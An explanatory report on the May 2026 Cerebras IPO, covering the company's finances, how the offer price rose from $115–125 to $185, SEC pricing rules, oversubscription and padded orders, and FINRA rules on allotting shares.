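# Pricing, oversubscription and first-day trading of the Cerebras IPO

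## The company, the offering and how a US IPO is priced

Cerebras Systems is a company in Sunnyvale, California, that makes computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2026 it held its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. On 13 May Cerebras (2026) announced that it was selling 30 million shares at an offer price of $185 each. The stock opened on the Nasdaq exchange the next day at $350 and closed at $311.07, 68% above the offer price, according to Pipeline Road's *Cerebras Shares Close Up 68% at $311 on Nasdaq Debut* (2026). On 30 November it closed about 46% below the offer price, near $100, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). A partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lifted the stock by about 26% during trading on 1 December,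 but it was still roughly a third below the offer price.

The sale raised $5.55 billion. On the first day of trading, Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) called it the largest IPO of 2026. It remained the largest for four weeks, until SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, began trading on 12 June. SpaceX sold about 556 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion, more than thirteen times as much as Cerebras.

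### What Cerebras makes and what it earned

Chip factories normally print many copies of a chip on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece and uses it as a single processor. The current version has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, 58 times larger than Nvidia's B200 chip, and carries 900,000 processing cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. Cerebras makes the chip this large to avoid moving data from one chip to another, which takes time and electricity. Every wafer has some flaws. A factory that makes small chips can throw out the bad ones, but a wafer-sized chip is bound to contain a few flaws, so Cerebras builds in spare parts and routes the work around the defects.

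Cerebras sells computing for fast inference, the stage at which a trained AI model produces answers. It advertises that, in tests on open-source models, its systems produce answers up to 15 times faster than the leading systems built on graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells. Some customers buy whole machines, and others rent computing time over the internet.

Cerebras published two years of audited accounts in its prospectus, the legal document that describes a company and the shares it is selling. Two years is the minimum that a 2012 law allows for a company of this size.

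| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Gross profit (revenue less the direct cost of what was sold) | 122.7 | 199.1 |
| Operating result | −101.4 | −145.9 |
| Gain or loss on a forward contract | −401.3 | +363.3 |
| Net result | −481.6 | +237.8 |

Revenue grew by 76%, but the business itself lost more money than the year before. Research and development cost $243.3 million in 2025, more than the gross profit. The net profit of $237.8 million came from other income, nearly all of it from the accounting for a forward contract, which is an agreement to complete a deal later on terms set now. While such a contract is open, the company may have to book changes in its value as gains or losses, even though no customer has paid anything. The contract produced most of the 2024 loss and, in 2025, a gain larger than the net profit. Without it, Cerebras would have lost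 about $80 million in 2024 and about $126 million in 2025.

The item was easy to miss. News Quantified's *AI chipmaker Cerebras files for IPO following mega deal with OpenAI*, a summary of the filing for traders, described the company as having turned profitable and took the net income as a sign of improving profitability, but the operating results suggest that profitability worsened.

The revenue also came from very few customers. In 2025, 62% came from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in the United Arab Emirates, and 24% from the Emirati technology group G42. Accounting rules treat the two as related parties, so 86% of revenue depended on something close to a single relationship.

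Cerebras did, however, have a contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that it valued at more than $20 billion. OpenAI agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity over several years (the industry measures data centres by the power they draw). The contract's value is nearly forty times the company's 2025 revenue, so investors who paid $185 a share were paying mostly for future sales, which were not guaranteed. If Cerebras fails to deliver the capacity on schedule, OpenAI may cancel part or all of the agreement, and Cerebras may then have to immediately repay a $1 billion loan that came with it. The agreement also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors, which makes it harder to find other large customers.

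The IPO was the company's second attempt to go public. Cerebras first filed in September 2024, and G42 supplied 85% of its revenue that year. It withdrew the filing in October 2025, shortly after raising $1.1 billion from private investors at $36.23 a share. It filed again in 2026, after signing the OpenAI contract.

### The terms of the sale

Cerebras issued 30 million new shares, and no existing shareholders sold in the offering, so the proceeds went to the company. In a US IPO, a group of banks called underwriters buys the shares from the company at a discount and resells them to investors at the offer price, which was $185 for Cerebras. The discount was $4.3475 a share, or 2.35%, compared with a typical 4% to 7%. The underwriters earned $130.4 million, and Cerebras received $5.42 billion before about $11 million of other expenses. The underwriters also got a 30-day option to buy up to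 4.5 million more shares on the same terms.

Cerebras earmarked $416.1 million of the proceeds for the taxes due when employees' stock awards vested with the IPO. It gave no detailed plan for the rest, naming only general corporate purposes such as operating costs and capital spending.

Buyers in the IPO acquired about 14% of the company's 215.1 million shares but less than 1% of the votes, because their Class A shares carry one vote each. The founders, employees and earlier investors held Class B shares, which carry 20 votes each.

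### From the filing to the first trade

Four parties take part in a US IPO before trading begins. The company sells shares to the underwriters, who resell most of them to large investors such as mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds. The fourth party is the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose role is narrower than many buyers assume.

The process starts when the company files a registration statement with the SEC. The main part of this statement is the prospectus. SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed what the law requires and ask for corrections or additions. They do not judge whether the shares are worth the price. The front page of every prospectus must include a notice of this, and the Cerebras notice states that the SEC and state regulators "have not approved or disapproved these securities".

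The preliminary prospectus comes next. It is nearly complete and gives the number of shares on offer and a price range. The range shows roughly what price the company and its banks have in mind, so investors can decide whether they are interested and for how much. It is not binding, and Cerebras began with $115–125, moved to $150–160 and then priced above that. In practice, a company does not have to give a range. SpaceX named a single price of $135 before its investor meetings had started.

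After the price range is published, executives and bankers spend a week or two presenting the company to fund managers in meetings known as the roadshow. Meanwhile, the banks record orders in the order book, which lists how many shares each investor wants and at what price. Some investors will accept whatever price the company sets, while others place a limit order, which states the most they will pay. US law forbids the banks to complete a sale until the SEC declares the registration statement effective, so investors can still reduce or cancel their orders.

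Executives and the lead banks usually set the price in one evening, after the stock market has closed. For Cerebras this was Wednesday 13 May. They review the order book, agree on a price and sign the underwriting agreement, which binds the underwriters to buy the shares. They also decide how many shares each investor receives, a step called allotment. Fourteen banks underwrote the Cerebras offering, led by Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS.

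Trading opened on Thursday 14 May. A new stock has no previous market price, so Nasdaq collects buy and sell orders and uses them to set a single price for the opening trade. The money from that trade goes to the sellers, not the company. The sellers are mainly investors who were allotted shares the night before, and they gain whatever a buyer pays above $185.

The IPO was due to settle on Friday 15 May, when the underwriters would pay Cerebras and deliver the shares to investors. Ordinary US stock trades settle one business day after the deal, so an investor who paid $350 on the exchange the day before was due to receive shares on the same day as one who paid $185 in the IPO.

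### Why the offer price is negotiated and the trading price is not

Cerebras shares had no public market before 14 May, so there was no market price to use in the contract for the sale of 30 million shares. According to the prospectus, the price "was determined by negotiations between us and the representatives", meaning the lead underwriters. Cerebras said that the two sides considered, among other things, the prospects of the company and its industry, its recent sales and earnings, and how the market valued similar companies relative to their sales and earnings.

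Those measures could not have determined a single price. Comparing earnings means little for a company whose only profit came from a forward contract. Comparing sales works better, but the result depends heavily on whether one uses the $510 million from 2025 or the far larger sums OpenAI had agreed to pay later. The list in the prospectus does not mention the order book, although the price rose from $115–125 to $185 while the banks were collecting orders.

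Buyers and sellers on the exchange set the trading price, which can change with each new order. Neither Cerebras nor Morgan Stanley chose the prices of $350 and $311.07. The company's proceeds were fixed at $180.65 a share on Wednesday evening, so it had no claim on the higher prices paid on Thursday.

At the same percentage fee, each additional $10 on the offer price would have brought Cerebras about $293 million, but the company also had reasons not to negotiate for the highest possible price. It said the IPO was partly meant to give it easier access to the stock market in future and to make potential partners more aware of it, and a stock that falls below its offer price in the first week helps with neither. Existing shareholders were also keeping about 185 million shares, so the share price over the following months and years mattered much more to them than the offer price of the 30 million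 new shares.

The banks' interests are more mixed. Their fee is a percentage, so they also earn more when the price is higher, but the same $10 increase would have been worth only about $7 million to all fourteen banks combined. If they agree to a price that investors then refuse, they are left with the unsold shares and take the loss. They also have a reason to keep the funds that buy new shares happy, because they sell to the same funds year after year, while a company goes public only once.

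Some of the underwriters also had a reason to avoid setting the price too low. Cerebras had given them first refusal on a leading role in any further share sale it made up to September 2026, and a bank that hopes to run the next sale wants the company to be happy with the first. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, counts that right as part of the underwriters' pay and values it at 1% of the offering's proceeds, or about $55 million. Still, because underwriters risk being stuck with unsold shares, they are probably more comfortable with a price slightly too low than with one slightly too high.

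The funds placing orders want the lowest price that will still get them shares. They know best how much they would pay, but have little reason to reveal it, since a fund that admits it would pay $250 a share helps push up the price it will be charged. The company and its banks have only a few days to infer what the funds would pay from the orders that come in.

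## Setting the price: from $115–125 to $185

Cerebras and its banks took nine days, from 4 to 13 May, to set the IPO price. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) initially offered 28 million shares at $115–125 each. By Friday 8 May investors had ordered more than 20 times that number, and the company expected to raise the range to $125–135, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Plan Raising IPO Price Range* (2026). On Sunday, Wang (2026) reported for Reuters in *Cerebras to raise IPO price range to $150-$160 as demand surges* that the company was now considering $150–160 and wanted to sell 30 million shares. Cerebras filed these terms on Monday 11 May in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By Tuesday evening it was telling investors to expect a price above $160, according to Bloomberg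 Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Guide IPO Pricing Above Range* (2026), and on Wednesday it settled on $185.

| Date | Step | Shares | Price | Gross proceeds | $185 compared with the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | First range filed | 28 million | $115–125 | $3.22–3.50 billion | +54% |
| 8 May | Higher range reported but never filed | 28 million (assumed) | $125–135 | $3.50–3.78 billion | +42% |
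| 11 May | Second range filed | 30 million | $150–160 | $4.50–4.80 billion | +19% |
| 13 May | Offer price agreed | 30 million | $185 | $5.55 billion | – |

Gross proceeds here are the price multiplied by the number of shares, before the banks' fee and without the underwriters' option.

The bottom of the range Cerebras filed on Monday was $15 above the top of the range it was planning on Friday, a jump that is hard to explain. News reports attributed the increase to strong demand, but on Friday orders were already more than 20 times the size of the offering. Perhaps the banks learned over the weekend how much the largest funds would pay, or perhaps Bloomberg's sources knew only an early version of the plan.

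Even before that, investors had expressed early interest in more than $10 billion of shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cerebras to Boost Price of IPO to as High as $160* (2026). That was nearly three times the most Cerebras could raise at its first price range, so the banks probably did not think of $125 as the limit when they published that range.

### Choosing the first range

Banks usually start valuing a company for an IPO by looking at similar listed companies. They divide each company's market value by its annual sales or earnings, choose a multiple that seems fair for the new company, and apply it to a forecast. Suppose similar companies trade at 15 times next year's expected sales. If the banks expect Cerebras to have sales of $2 billion, the company is worth $30 billion, or about $139 for each of its 215.1 million shares. If they expect $3 billion, the price is about $209 a share.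 Both forecasts could be reasonable because Cerebras's revenue depends on how fast it can deliver on one very large contract.

The pricing factors that Cerebras listed in its final prospectus fit this method, since they include the market's valuation of similar companies. But the list does not name those companies or give the factors weights, so nobody outside the negotiations can use it to reconstruct the $115–125 range or the $185 price.

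The prices private investors recently paid are another guide. Cerebras was valued at about $4 billion in a November 2021 funding round and $8.1 billion in a September 2025 round. In February 2026 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $23 billion, about 45 times its 2025 revenue. The contract with OpenAI, announced in January, probably explains much of the increase from $8.1 billion. After the February round, Cerebras began a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which gave public investors a reason to pay somewhat more than private ones had.

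At the offer price of $185, Cerebras was worth $56.4 billion, more than double the valuation private investors gave it in February, according to Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*. That figure includes shares that Cerebras may issue later, for example to employees with stock options, as private valuations usually do. Counted the same way, the $120 midpoint of the first range valued the company at roughly $36 billion, already over 50% more than in February.

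Banks also have tactical reasons to start below their own estimate. Funds have to do a lot of work to value an unfamiliar company, and a low range makes more of them willing to do it. Hesitant investors see a later increase as a sign that others want the shares, and a cut as a sign that the sale is going badly. Cooley's *Final Changes* (2025), a law firm's guide to resizing an IPO at the last minute, describes a higher range as a possible "strategic marketing signal" and a new filing when demand is weak as a warning to the market. A company that raises its range therefore gets good publicity from a final price that would have been embarrassing if it had cut its range to get there.

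A low first range works against the seller, because everyone judges later ranges against it. By 13 May Cerebras could describe $185 as 54% more than it had first hoped for, which made it harder to argue for $220. IB Interview Questions, a training site for would-be bankers, says ranges usually rise by $1–3 a share, which would be 5–15% on a $20 stock. Cerebras raised both ends of its range by $35, or about 29% at the midpoint, and then set the offer price $30 above the new midpoint. The site is a weak source for what is typical, but an increase of this size was clearly unusual.

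### Raising the price or selling more shares

Orders far exceeded the shares on offer, and Cerebras responded mostly by raising the price rather than selling more shares. It increased the number of shares by 7% and the price by 54% from the first midpoint of $120. This raised gross proceeds by $2.19 billion, from $3.36 billion at that midpoint to $5.55 billion. The higher price on the original 28 million shares accounts for $1.82 billion of the increase, or 83%, and the 2 million additional shares, sold at $185, account for the other $370 million.

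Existing shareholders had good reason to prefer a higher price to a larger offering. Raising $5.55 billion at $125 a share would have meant selling 44.4 million shares and left them with about 81% of the company. By selling 30 million at $185, they kept 86%. Cerebras had also published no plan that required a specific sum beyond the $416.1 million it needed for employees' taxes, so it had little reason to sell more of the company just because investors wanted to buy it.

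Selling more shares would have filled more of the orders, given the market more stock to trade on the first day, and raised more cash while investors were eager to provide it. Cerebras could expect to spend heavily, because it had to build 750 megawatts of computing capacity for one customer. But if the orders were genuine, they totaled 20 times the original offering, and even doubling it to 60 million shares would have filled only a small part of them.

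Raising the price at the last minute is also easier than adding shares. A company registers its shares with the SEC, and if it adds more after the registration takes effect, it must file a new registration statement for them. According to Cooley, this can be a short form that takes effect immediately, but the company has to file it before the banks confirm orders, with a new consent from its auditors and another legal opinion. If the company has paid its SEC fee on a stated number of shares, it can raise the price without registering anything more. Cerebras made its one change to the number of shares on 11 May, before its registration took effect, and changed only the price on the final evening.

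The underwriters' fee rose with the price. They received $130.4 million, whereas the same 2.35% rate on 28 million shares at $120 would have earned them about $79 million. They could sell some of the shares to other dealers at up to $2.6085 below the offer price, passing on as much as 60% of their fee on those shares. Crédit Agricole is listed with the banks on the cover but committed to buy no shares. It was Cerebras's financial adviser, for a separate payment of up to 1.67% of the underwriters' total fee, or about $2.2 million.

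### How far the rules let the price move

SEC rules require a company going public to give a good-faith estimate of the price range in its preliminary prospectus. For shares priced above $10, SEC staff do not accept a range wider than 20% of its top price. Cerebras could therefore have started with $100–125 and moved to $128–160. It chose $115–125 and then $150–160, with widths of 8% and 6% of the top price. A narrow range gives investors a clearer idea of the price the seller wants, but strong demand can more easily push the final price above it.

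Rule 430A allowed Cerebras to price above its range. It lets the SEC declare a registration statement effective before the price is filled in. The company and its banks then agree on a price, and the company files a final prospectus containing it within two business days. Legally, the price counts as part of the registration statement from the moment the statement took effect.

Under the SEC's *§ 230.430A* (2014), the company can rely on this procedure without further questions if the changes in price and volume together represent "no more than a 20% change in the maximum aggregate offering price", which is the most that the registered offering could raise. For an increase, SEC staff measure the 20% from the high end of the range, and Cooley includes the shares in the underwriters' option. The table shows this calculation for both Cerebras filings, assuming that each registered the full number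 of shares at the top of its range.

| Filing | Top price × shares, including the option | With 20% added | Highest price for the same shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | $125 × 32.2 million = $4.03 billion | $4.83 billion | $150 |
| 11 May | $160 × 34.5 million = $5.52 billion | $6.62 billion | $192 |

MT Newswires' *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Could Raise Up To $5.52 Billion in Upsized IPO* (2026) gives the same maximum for the second filing. At $185, the 34.5 million shares came to $6.38 billion, which was 15.6% above that maximum and within the allowance.

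The table also shows that raising the range to $150–160 on 11 May allowed Cerebras to price at $185 two days later without amending the registration again. That price was 48% above the top of the first range, far outside the allowance. Even the $125–135 range that Cerebras was reportedly planning on 8 May would have allowed only $162. Whether it chose the second range with a higher price in mind is unknown, though its lawyers would certainly have calculated the limit.

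Cerebras could legally have priced its shares above $192. Under SEC staff guidance (2021), a change beyond the 20% threshold requires an amendment only if it materially alters the company's earlier disclosures. At $200 a share, Cerebras would have raised $450 million more than at $185, before fees. It had set aside most of the proceeds for general purposes, so its lawyers could have argued that the extra money changed little for investors. The allowance applies to the total value of the offering, so Cerebras could also have stayed within it at a higher price by selling fewer shares. With 27 million shares and a proportionally smaller option, the highest price within the allowance would have been about $213.

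Selling fewer shares would have disappointed investors who were already getting far fewer than they had ordered. Going past 20% would have forced the lawyers to decide, in the few hours between the SEC's approval and the confirmation of orders, whether the change was material. If they decided it was, the company would have had to amend the registration and wait for the SEC to declare it effective again. If they wrongly decided it was not, investors who later lost money would have had grounds to sue. Cerebras could have avoided this decision by filing a third range on 12 May, but a new filing needs new consent from the auditors and may bring more comments from SEC staff.

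Delay was risky in this market. Nick Smith, an analyst at the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital, told Morningstar that the AI sector "can turn on a dime", and thought this might explain why Cerebras went public when it did, ahead of larger companies that could overshadow it. So the banks would probably have wanted a strong reason to price above $192 that evening, but this does not explain why they stopped at $185. A price of $190 would also have been within the allowance, and at the same percentage fee it would have brought Cerebras about $146 million more.

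### Why banks raise the price only part of the way

*How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues*, by Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt (1989), offers a theory of why banks stop short of the price that demand would support, even when no rule makes them. Large investors know more about demand than the bank does but have little reason to reveal it. The bank therefore has to reward them for revealing it, which it can do by giving them larger allotments and pricing the shares below what they are worth.

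Suppose a fund believes that Cerebras shares are worth $250. If it hides its enthusiasm, the offer price will be $155 and the fund will gain $95 on each share it receives. If it reveals its enthusiasm, the price will be $185 and the gain will be $65. Honesty pays if

shares for an honest fund × $65 ≥ shares for a silent fund × $95.

If the bank gives an honest fund 100,000 shares, that fund gains $6.5 million, so the bank must give a silent one no more than about 68,000. If the bank instead raised the price all the way to $250 on the good news, the honest fund would gain nothing, however many shares it received, and would have no reason to report the demand. The bank must therefore raise the price only part of the way, leaving some of the gain to the investors who told it about the demand. Economists call this partial adjustment.

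Banks and funds also meet again in later offerings. A bank can leave a fund out of those offerings if it suspects the fund of hiding its demand, so a fund that values them will disclose its demand honestly for a smaller discount in this one. In the model, the bank gives priority to its regular investors partly for this reason.

If banks pass on only part of the good news, as the theory predicts, stocks priced above the range should also rise the most when trading begins. Kathleen Weiss Hanley tested this in *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993), using 1,430 US IPOs from January 1983 to September 1987. Stocks priced above their range gained about 21% on average at the start of trading, while those priced below it gained less than 1%. Companies that priced above the range were also more likely to increase the number of shares they sold.

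Cerebras follows this pattern. It priced above its range, sold slightly more shares than it had planned, and rose 68% on the first day. The first closing price of $311.07 was $191 above the first midpoint of $120, and the offer price accounted for $65 of that increase, or about a third. The size of the first-day gain is harder to explain this way, because it was more than three times Hanley's average for stocks priced above the range, and funds hardly needed a profit of $126 a share to tell the banks what they thought. The closing price also reflects buyers who weren't in the order book, so it may well be higher than anything the funds had told the banks they would pay.

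Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter (2002), in *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?*, raised a more general objection. They found that offer prices also adjust only partly to movements in the overall stock market, which are public, so a bank has no need to reward investors for revealing them. Their own explanation is that owners who learn during the roadshow that they are much richer than they expected do not bargain hard over the last part of the price, because the good news outweighs the loss from selling some shares too cheaply.

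This fits Cerebras at least as well. The existing holders kept about 185 million shares, which were worth $12 billion more at $185 than at $120. After that gain in nine days, another $10 or $20 on the 30 million new shares may not have seemed worth arguing over with the banks. The price alone can't show which explanation is right, since both predict only a partial increase. A list of who received shares would help, because Benveniste and Spindt's theory requires the banks to have favoured the funds that revealed strong demand early. Underwriters do not normally publish such lists.

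## Taking orders and allotting shares: what "20 times oversubscribed" means

An IPO's oversubscription is the ratio of shares ordered to shares offered. On 8 May, unnamed sources told Bloomberg Law that investors had ordered more than 20 times the 28 million shares Cerebras was then offering at $115–125 each. Those orders came to at least 560 million shares, worth $64–70 billion. Cerebras would have 215.1 million shares after the sale, so investors had ordered more than two and a half times as many shares as would exist. All US IPOs in 2026 had raised $22.3 billion by 13 May, about a third of the value of those orders, according to Reuters' *Cerebras prices IPO at $185 per share to raise $5.55 billion* (2026).

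Investors almost certainly had less than $64 billion ready to spend on Cerebras. How to interpret that figure depends largely on who counted the orders, at what price, and how many shares the funds actually wanted.

### Where the figures came from

The earliest figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Target Up to $4 Billion* (2026), which reported on 1 May that there was early interest in more than $10 billion of shares. SEC rules let a company and its banks sound out large investors in this way before the roadshow. Cerebras had not yet published a price range, so the funds were probably telling the banks little more than that they wanted some shares at around the $40 billion valuation it was reportedly seeking.

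A week later the total was more than six times as large. On 10 May, Reuters also reported orders of more than 20 times the offering, citing its own unnamed sources. That makes it less likely that one person exaggerated the number, although both news agencies may have spoken to the same few people.

Later reports mostly repeated the figure. On 13 May, *AI chipmaker Cerebras raises US$5.6bil in biggest IPO*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star, still gave it as more than 20 times, although Cerebras was now offering 30 million shares and expected to charge $185. Reuters reported that evening that the orders had come before the increase in price and size and had led to it. The figure therefore probably describes demand at $115–125, and neither story gave a separate one for the higher prices.

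At $185 the multiple could have been much lower. If every fund had kept ordering the same number of shares, orders for 560 million shares against the 30 million offered would be 18.7 times. But many funds set their orders in dollars, based on how much of their portfolio they want in a stock. If every fund had kept its order at the same dollar amount, the total of about $67 billion at $120 a share would have bought 363 million shares at $185, or 12 times the offering. Funds that dropped out because of the price would have lowered the multiple further, while new orders would have raised it.

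The only higher number came from Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, who said after the first day of trading that the IPO was more than 25 times oversubscribed (Taipei Times, 2026). He did not say at what price. If he meant 30 million shares at $185, investors had ordered at least $139 billion of stock, about twice as much as on 8 May. He may instead have meant the highest count at any point in the sale. David Yakobovitch, whose firm DataPower Capital had invested in Cerebras a few months earlier, told Morningstar that the offering was 20 times oversubscribed. Outside investors do not normally see the order book, so he was probably repeating press reports.

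### Why funds order more than they want

A fund that wants 100,000 shares in a popular IPO knows it will receive only part of its order. If it expects to get a tenth, it orders a million. The fund pays nothing to place the larger order and can cancel it until the banks confirm the sale.

When every fund does this, the multiple rises even though demand has not changed. In the invented example below, funds really want 84 million shares, three times the 28 million on offer, and the banks fill the same percentage of every order.

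| Part of its order each fund expects to receive | Order from a fund that wants 100,000 shares | Total orders | Multiple | Shares that fund receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 84 million | 3 | 33,333 |
| One third | 300,000 | 252 million | 9 | 33,333 |
| One ninth | 900,000 | 756 million | 27 | 33,333 |

If every fund orders nine times what it wants, the multiple rises from 3 to 27, but each fund still gets a third of what it wanted, because the number of shares available hasn't changed. Even so, no fund can safely order only what it wants. If one fund ordered the 100,000 shares it wanted while all the others ordered nine times what they wanted, it would receive about 3,700.

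News of a high multiple encourages more of this. A fund manager who read on 8 May that orders were 20 times the offering had a reason to order more, because the banks could fill only about 5% of the orders.

Padding an order carries some risk. If other investors lose interest at the last minute, a fund that ordered 900,000 shares may receive all of them and have to pay $166.5 million, at $185 a share. Banks also know roughly how much money each fund manages and how it behaved in earlier IPOs, and they can cut or ignore an order they think is padded.

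Nobody outside the sale knows how much of the Cerebras order book was padding. In the example, orders reach 27 times the offering when real demand is only three times, so the reported figures could reflect real demand that low or several times higher. The stock opened at $350, so some investors were willing to pay far more than $185, but many who bought on the exchange had probably never placed an order with the banks.

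Heavy oversubscription also doesn't show that the shares are worth the offer price. Korean individual investors oversubscribed an AI infrastructure company's IPO 400 times, and the stock fell 32% on its first day (Ehsan, *Retail Investors Oversubscribed This AI IPO 400 Times. It Fell 32% Anyway*, 2026).

### What limit orders told the banks

By 5 May, the day after filing its first price range, Cerebras was telling institutions to state a number of shares and a maximum price in their orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cerebras Requires Limit Orders From IPO Buyers as Demand Grows* (2026). Morgan Stanley, the lead bank, wanted these limit orders to help gauge the "true level of demand" at different valuations. This suggests the bank did not expect a simple count of orders to be reliable.

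If a fund places an order without a price limit while the range is $115–125, the bank learns that the fund is interested at about $120 but not whether it would still buy at $185. When every order has a limit, the bank can add up how many shares investors would buy at each price.

The table shows an invented order book for 30 million shares. The last column assumes that funds want only a fifth of what they ordered.

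| Price | Orders with this limit | Orders still valid at this price | Multiple | Multiple without the padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | 180 million | 600 million | 20 | 4.0 |
| $160 | 150 million | 420 million | 14 | 2.8 |
| $185 | 120 million | 270 million | 9 | 1.8 |
| $200 | 90 million | 150 million | 5 | 1.0 |
| $250 | 60 million | 60 million | 2 | 0.4 |

The same orders make the offering 20 times subscribed at $125 and 9 times at $185, so a multiple means little without the price. If the orders are genuine, the banks can sell every share at $250. If funds want only a fifth of what they ordered, they will buy 12 million shares at $250 and leave the banks with 18 million unsold. At $200, a fifth of the orders would just cover the offering, and shares would go unsold if a single large fund changed its mind. A bank that did not know how much of this order book was real might well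 choose $185.

The real order book may have looked quite different. But this kind of uncertainty would help explain why the banks stopped at $185 when orders seemed so plentiful and they could have gone a few dollars higher under the SEC's 20% allowance.

Limit orders do not stop padding, because a fund can exaggerate how many shares it wants at any price. It can also understate the price it would pay, though this makes sense mainly for very large funds. A small fund's order hardly affects the offer price, so it gains little by understating its limit and may miss out on shares.

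The limits also went out of date quickly. A fund that had set a limit of $125 on 5 May had to raise it or drop out once Cerebras raised its price range to $150–160. The banks could then see which funds raised their limits and by how much. If Benveniste and Spindt's theory is right, the funds that set high new limits should have received more shares.

### How the banks divide the shares

If orders totaled 20 times the shares on offer and the banks cut every order equally, each investor would receive 5% of what it asked for, but banks rarely divide shares this way. The lead banks go through the orders investor by investor, usually with the company's executives. In a popular IPO, they commonly give most of the shares to a limited number of large funds and nothing to many smaller ones.

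The banks tend to favour funds that they expect to hold the shares for years, because selling immediately, known as flipping, can push the price down in the first days. They also tend to favour funds that may buy more shares once trading starts, regular customers, and investors that helped them judge the price.

An investor allotted 100,000 Cerebras shares for $18.5 million could have sold them for $31.1 million at the first day's close. A bank might be tempted to keep such shares for itself or trade them for favours. FINRA, which regulates brokers, has two main rules against this.

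FINRA's *5130. Restrictions on the Purchase and Sale of Initial Equity Public Offerings* generally bars a member firm from buying IPO shares for its own account, keeping shares it acquired as an underwriter, or selling them to an account in which a "restricted person" has an interest. Restricted persons include employees of brokerage firms, many of their close relatives, and people who manage investments for certain institutions. The rule protects the integrity of public offerings, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-37* (2019). For example, it prevents an underwriter from holding back shares at $185 to sell for its own profit at $350.

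FINRA's Rule 5131, which took effect in May 2011, bans quid pro quo allotments, in which an investor might, for example, pay a bank inflated trading commissions in return for IPO shares. It also bans "spinning", in which a bank allots shares to an executive or director of another company to win or keep that company's business. A bank may still favour a client that pays it ordinary commissions year after year. It would be hard for an outsider to tell whether the client was paying for good service or for IPO shares.

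The rule also limits how firms may discourage flipping. A firm may not take back a salesperson's commission on shares that a customer flipped unless the lead bank has imposed a penalty on the whole group of underwriters.

To apply these rules, banks need to know who benefits from each account, which can be hard to establish for funds that pool many people's savings. In 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve an exemption from Rule 5130 and the spinning ban for certain collective trust funds, which pool money from retirement plans.

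### What Cerebras knows and what it has published

Cerebras should have a detailed record of the orders and allotments. FINRA's *5131. New Issue Allocations and Distributions* requires the lead bank to report the orders regularly to the company's pricing committee, or to its board if it has no committee. These reports list each interested institution and the number of shares it wants. The bank must also report the final allotments.

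Cerebras could therefore see each institution's order while it was negotiating the price. It does not have to publish these reports and has not done so.

Cerebras published the number of shares each bank agreed to buy. Morgan Stanley took 9.84 million, or 33%, Citigroup and Barclays took 5.91 million each, and UBS took 3.26 million. These four took 83% of the offering. Eight smaller banks took the rest, and First Citizens and Crédit Agricole took none. These figures don't show which investors received the shares, because lead banks usually allot shares to institutions from a common order book.

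Later filings do not reveal the allotments either. Large US investment managers must report their quarter-end holdings, so their reports for 30 June show which of them owned Cerebras shares on that date. But a fund in those reports may have bought its shares on the exchange, and a fund that received shares at $185 and sold them all in May would not appear.

Neither Cerebras nor its banks have disclosed how many investors placed orders, how many shares those investors wanted at $185, how many of them received any, or how much of the offering went to the largest funds. A few funds may have received most of the shares, as often happens in popular IPOs, but no allocation data has been published to confirm it.

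### The shares reserved for people Cerebras chose

At Cerebras's request, the underwriters set aside up to 1.5 million shares, 5% of the offering, outside the normal allotment for people chosen by its management and certain long-tenured employees. Cerebras said these people could include business contacts, friends and family. Companies commonly set up such directed share programs, according to S&P Global (2021).

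The 1.5 million reserved shares cost $277.5 million at $185 each. The buyers paid the same price as everyone else but did not have to compete with large funds for an allotment. If they bought all the reserved shares, their combined gain was $189 million at the close of the first day.

Most buyers of the reserved shares could sell them immediately, because these shares carried no lock-up (an agreement not to sell for a set time after the IPO). Buyers who had already signed a lock-up for their other shares were still bound by it, but those agreements exempt shares bought in the IPO if selling them requires no public filing. An ordinary employee could therefore probably sell reserved shares at once, while directors and senior executives could not, because they must report their trades.

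The spinning ban generally does not cover shares that a company directs to people it chooses, as long as the bank has no influence over the choice. Cerebras could therefore offer shares to an executive at a customer or supplier, but a bank seeking business from that executive's company could not.

Each reserved share these people bought left one fewer for the general public, and the underwriters were to offer any they didn't buy to other investors. Cerebras has not said who the buyers were or how many shares they bought.

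### Whether individuals could buy at $185

Other individuals could buy at the offer price only through a broker that had shares to sell. Cerebras said the lead banks might allot some shares to underwriters for their online brokerage customers, but it did not say how many, and many prospectuses contain similar wording. Morgan Stanley owns the online broker E*Trade, and both Morgan Stanley and UBS manage money for wealthy clients, so some shares may have reached individuals this way.

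The underwriters did not intend to sell more than 5% of the shares to discretionary accounts, in which a broker can trade without asking the client each time. They could still sell to clients who made the decision themselves.

Access to IPO shares often depends on wealth. In 2021 S&P Global reported that some brokers, including Fidelity and Charles Schwab, let customers with roughly $100,000 or more in assets buy into IPOs. Some companies deliberately include smaller investors in their offerings. Bloomberg Law's *IPO Hopefuls Cater to Retail Crowd Driving Supersized Offerings* (2025) reports that Bullish, a crypto company that raised $1.1 billion in August 2025, gave them direct access through the online brokers SoFi and Robinhood.

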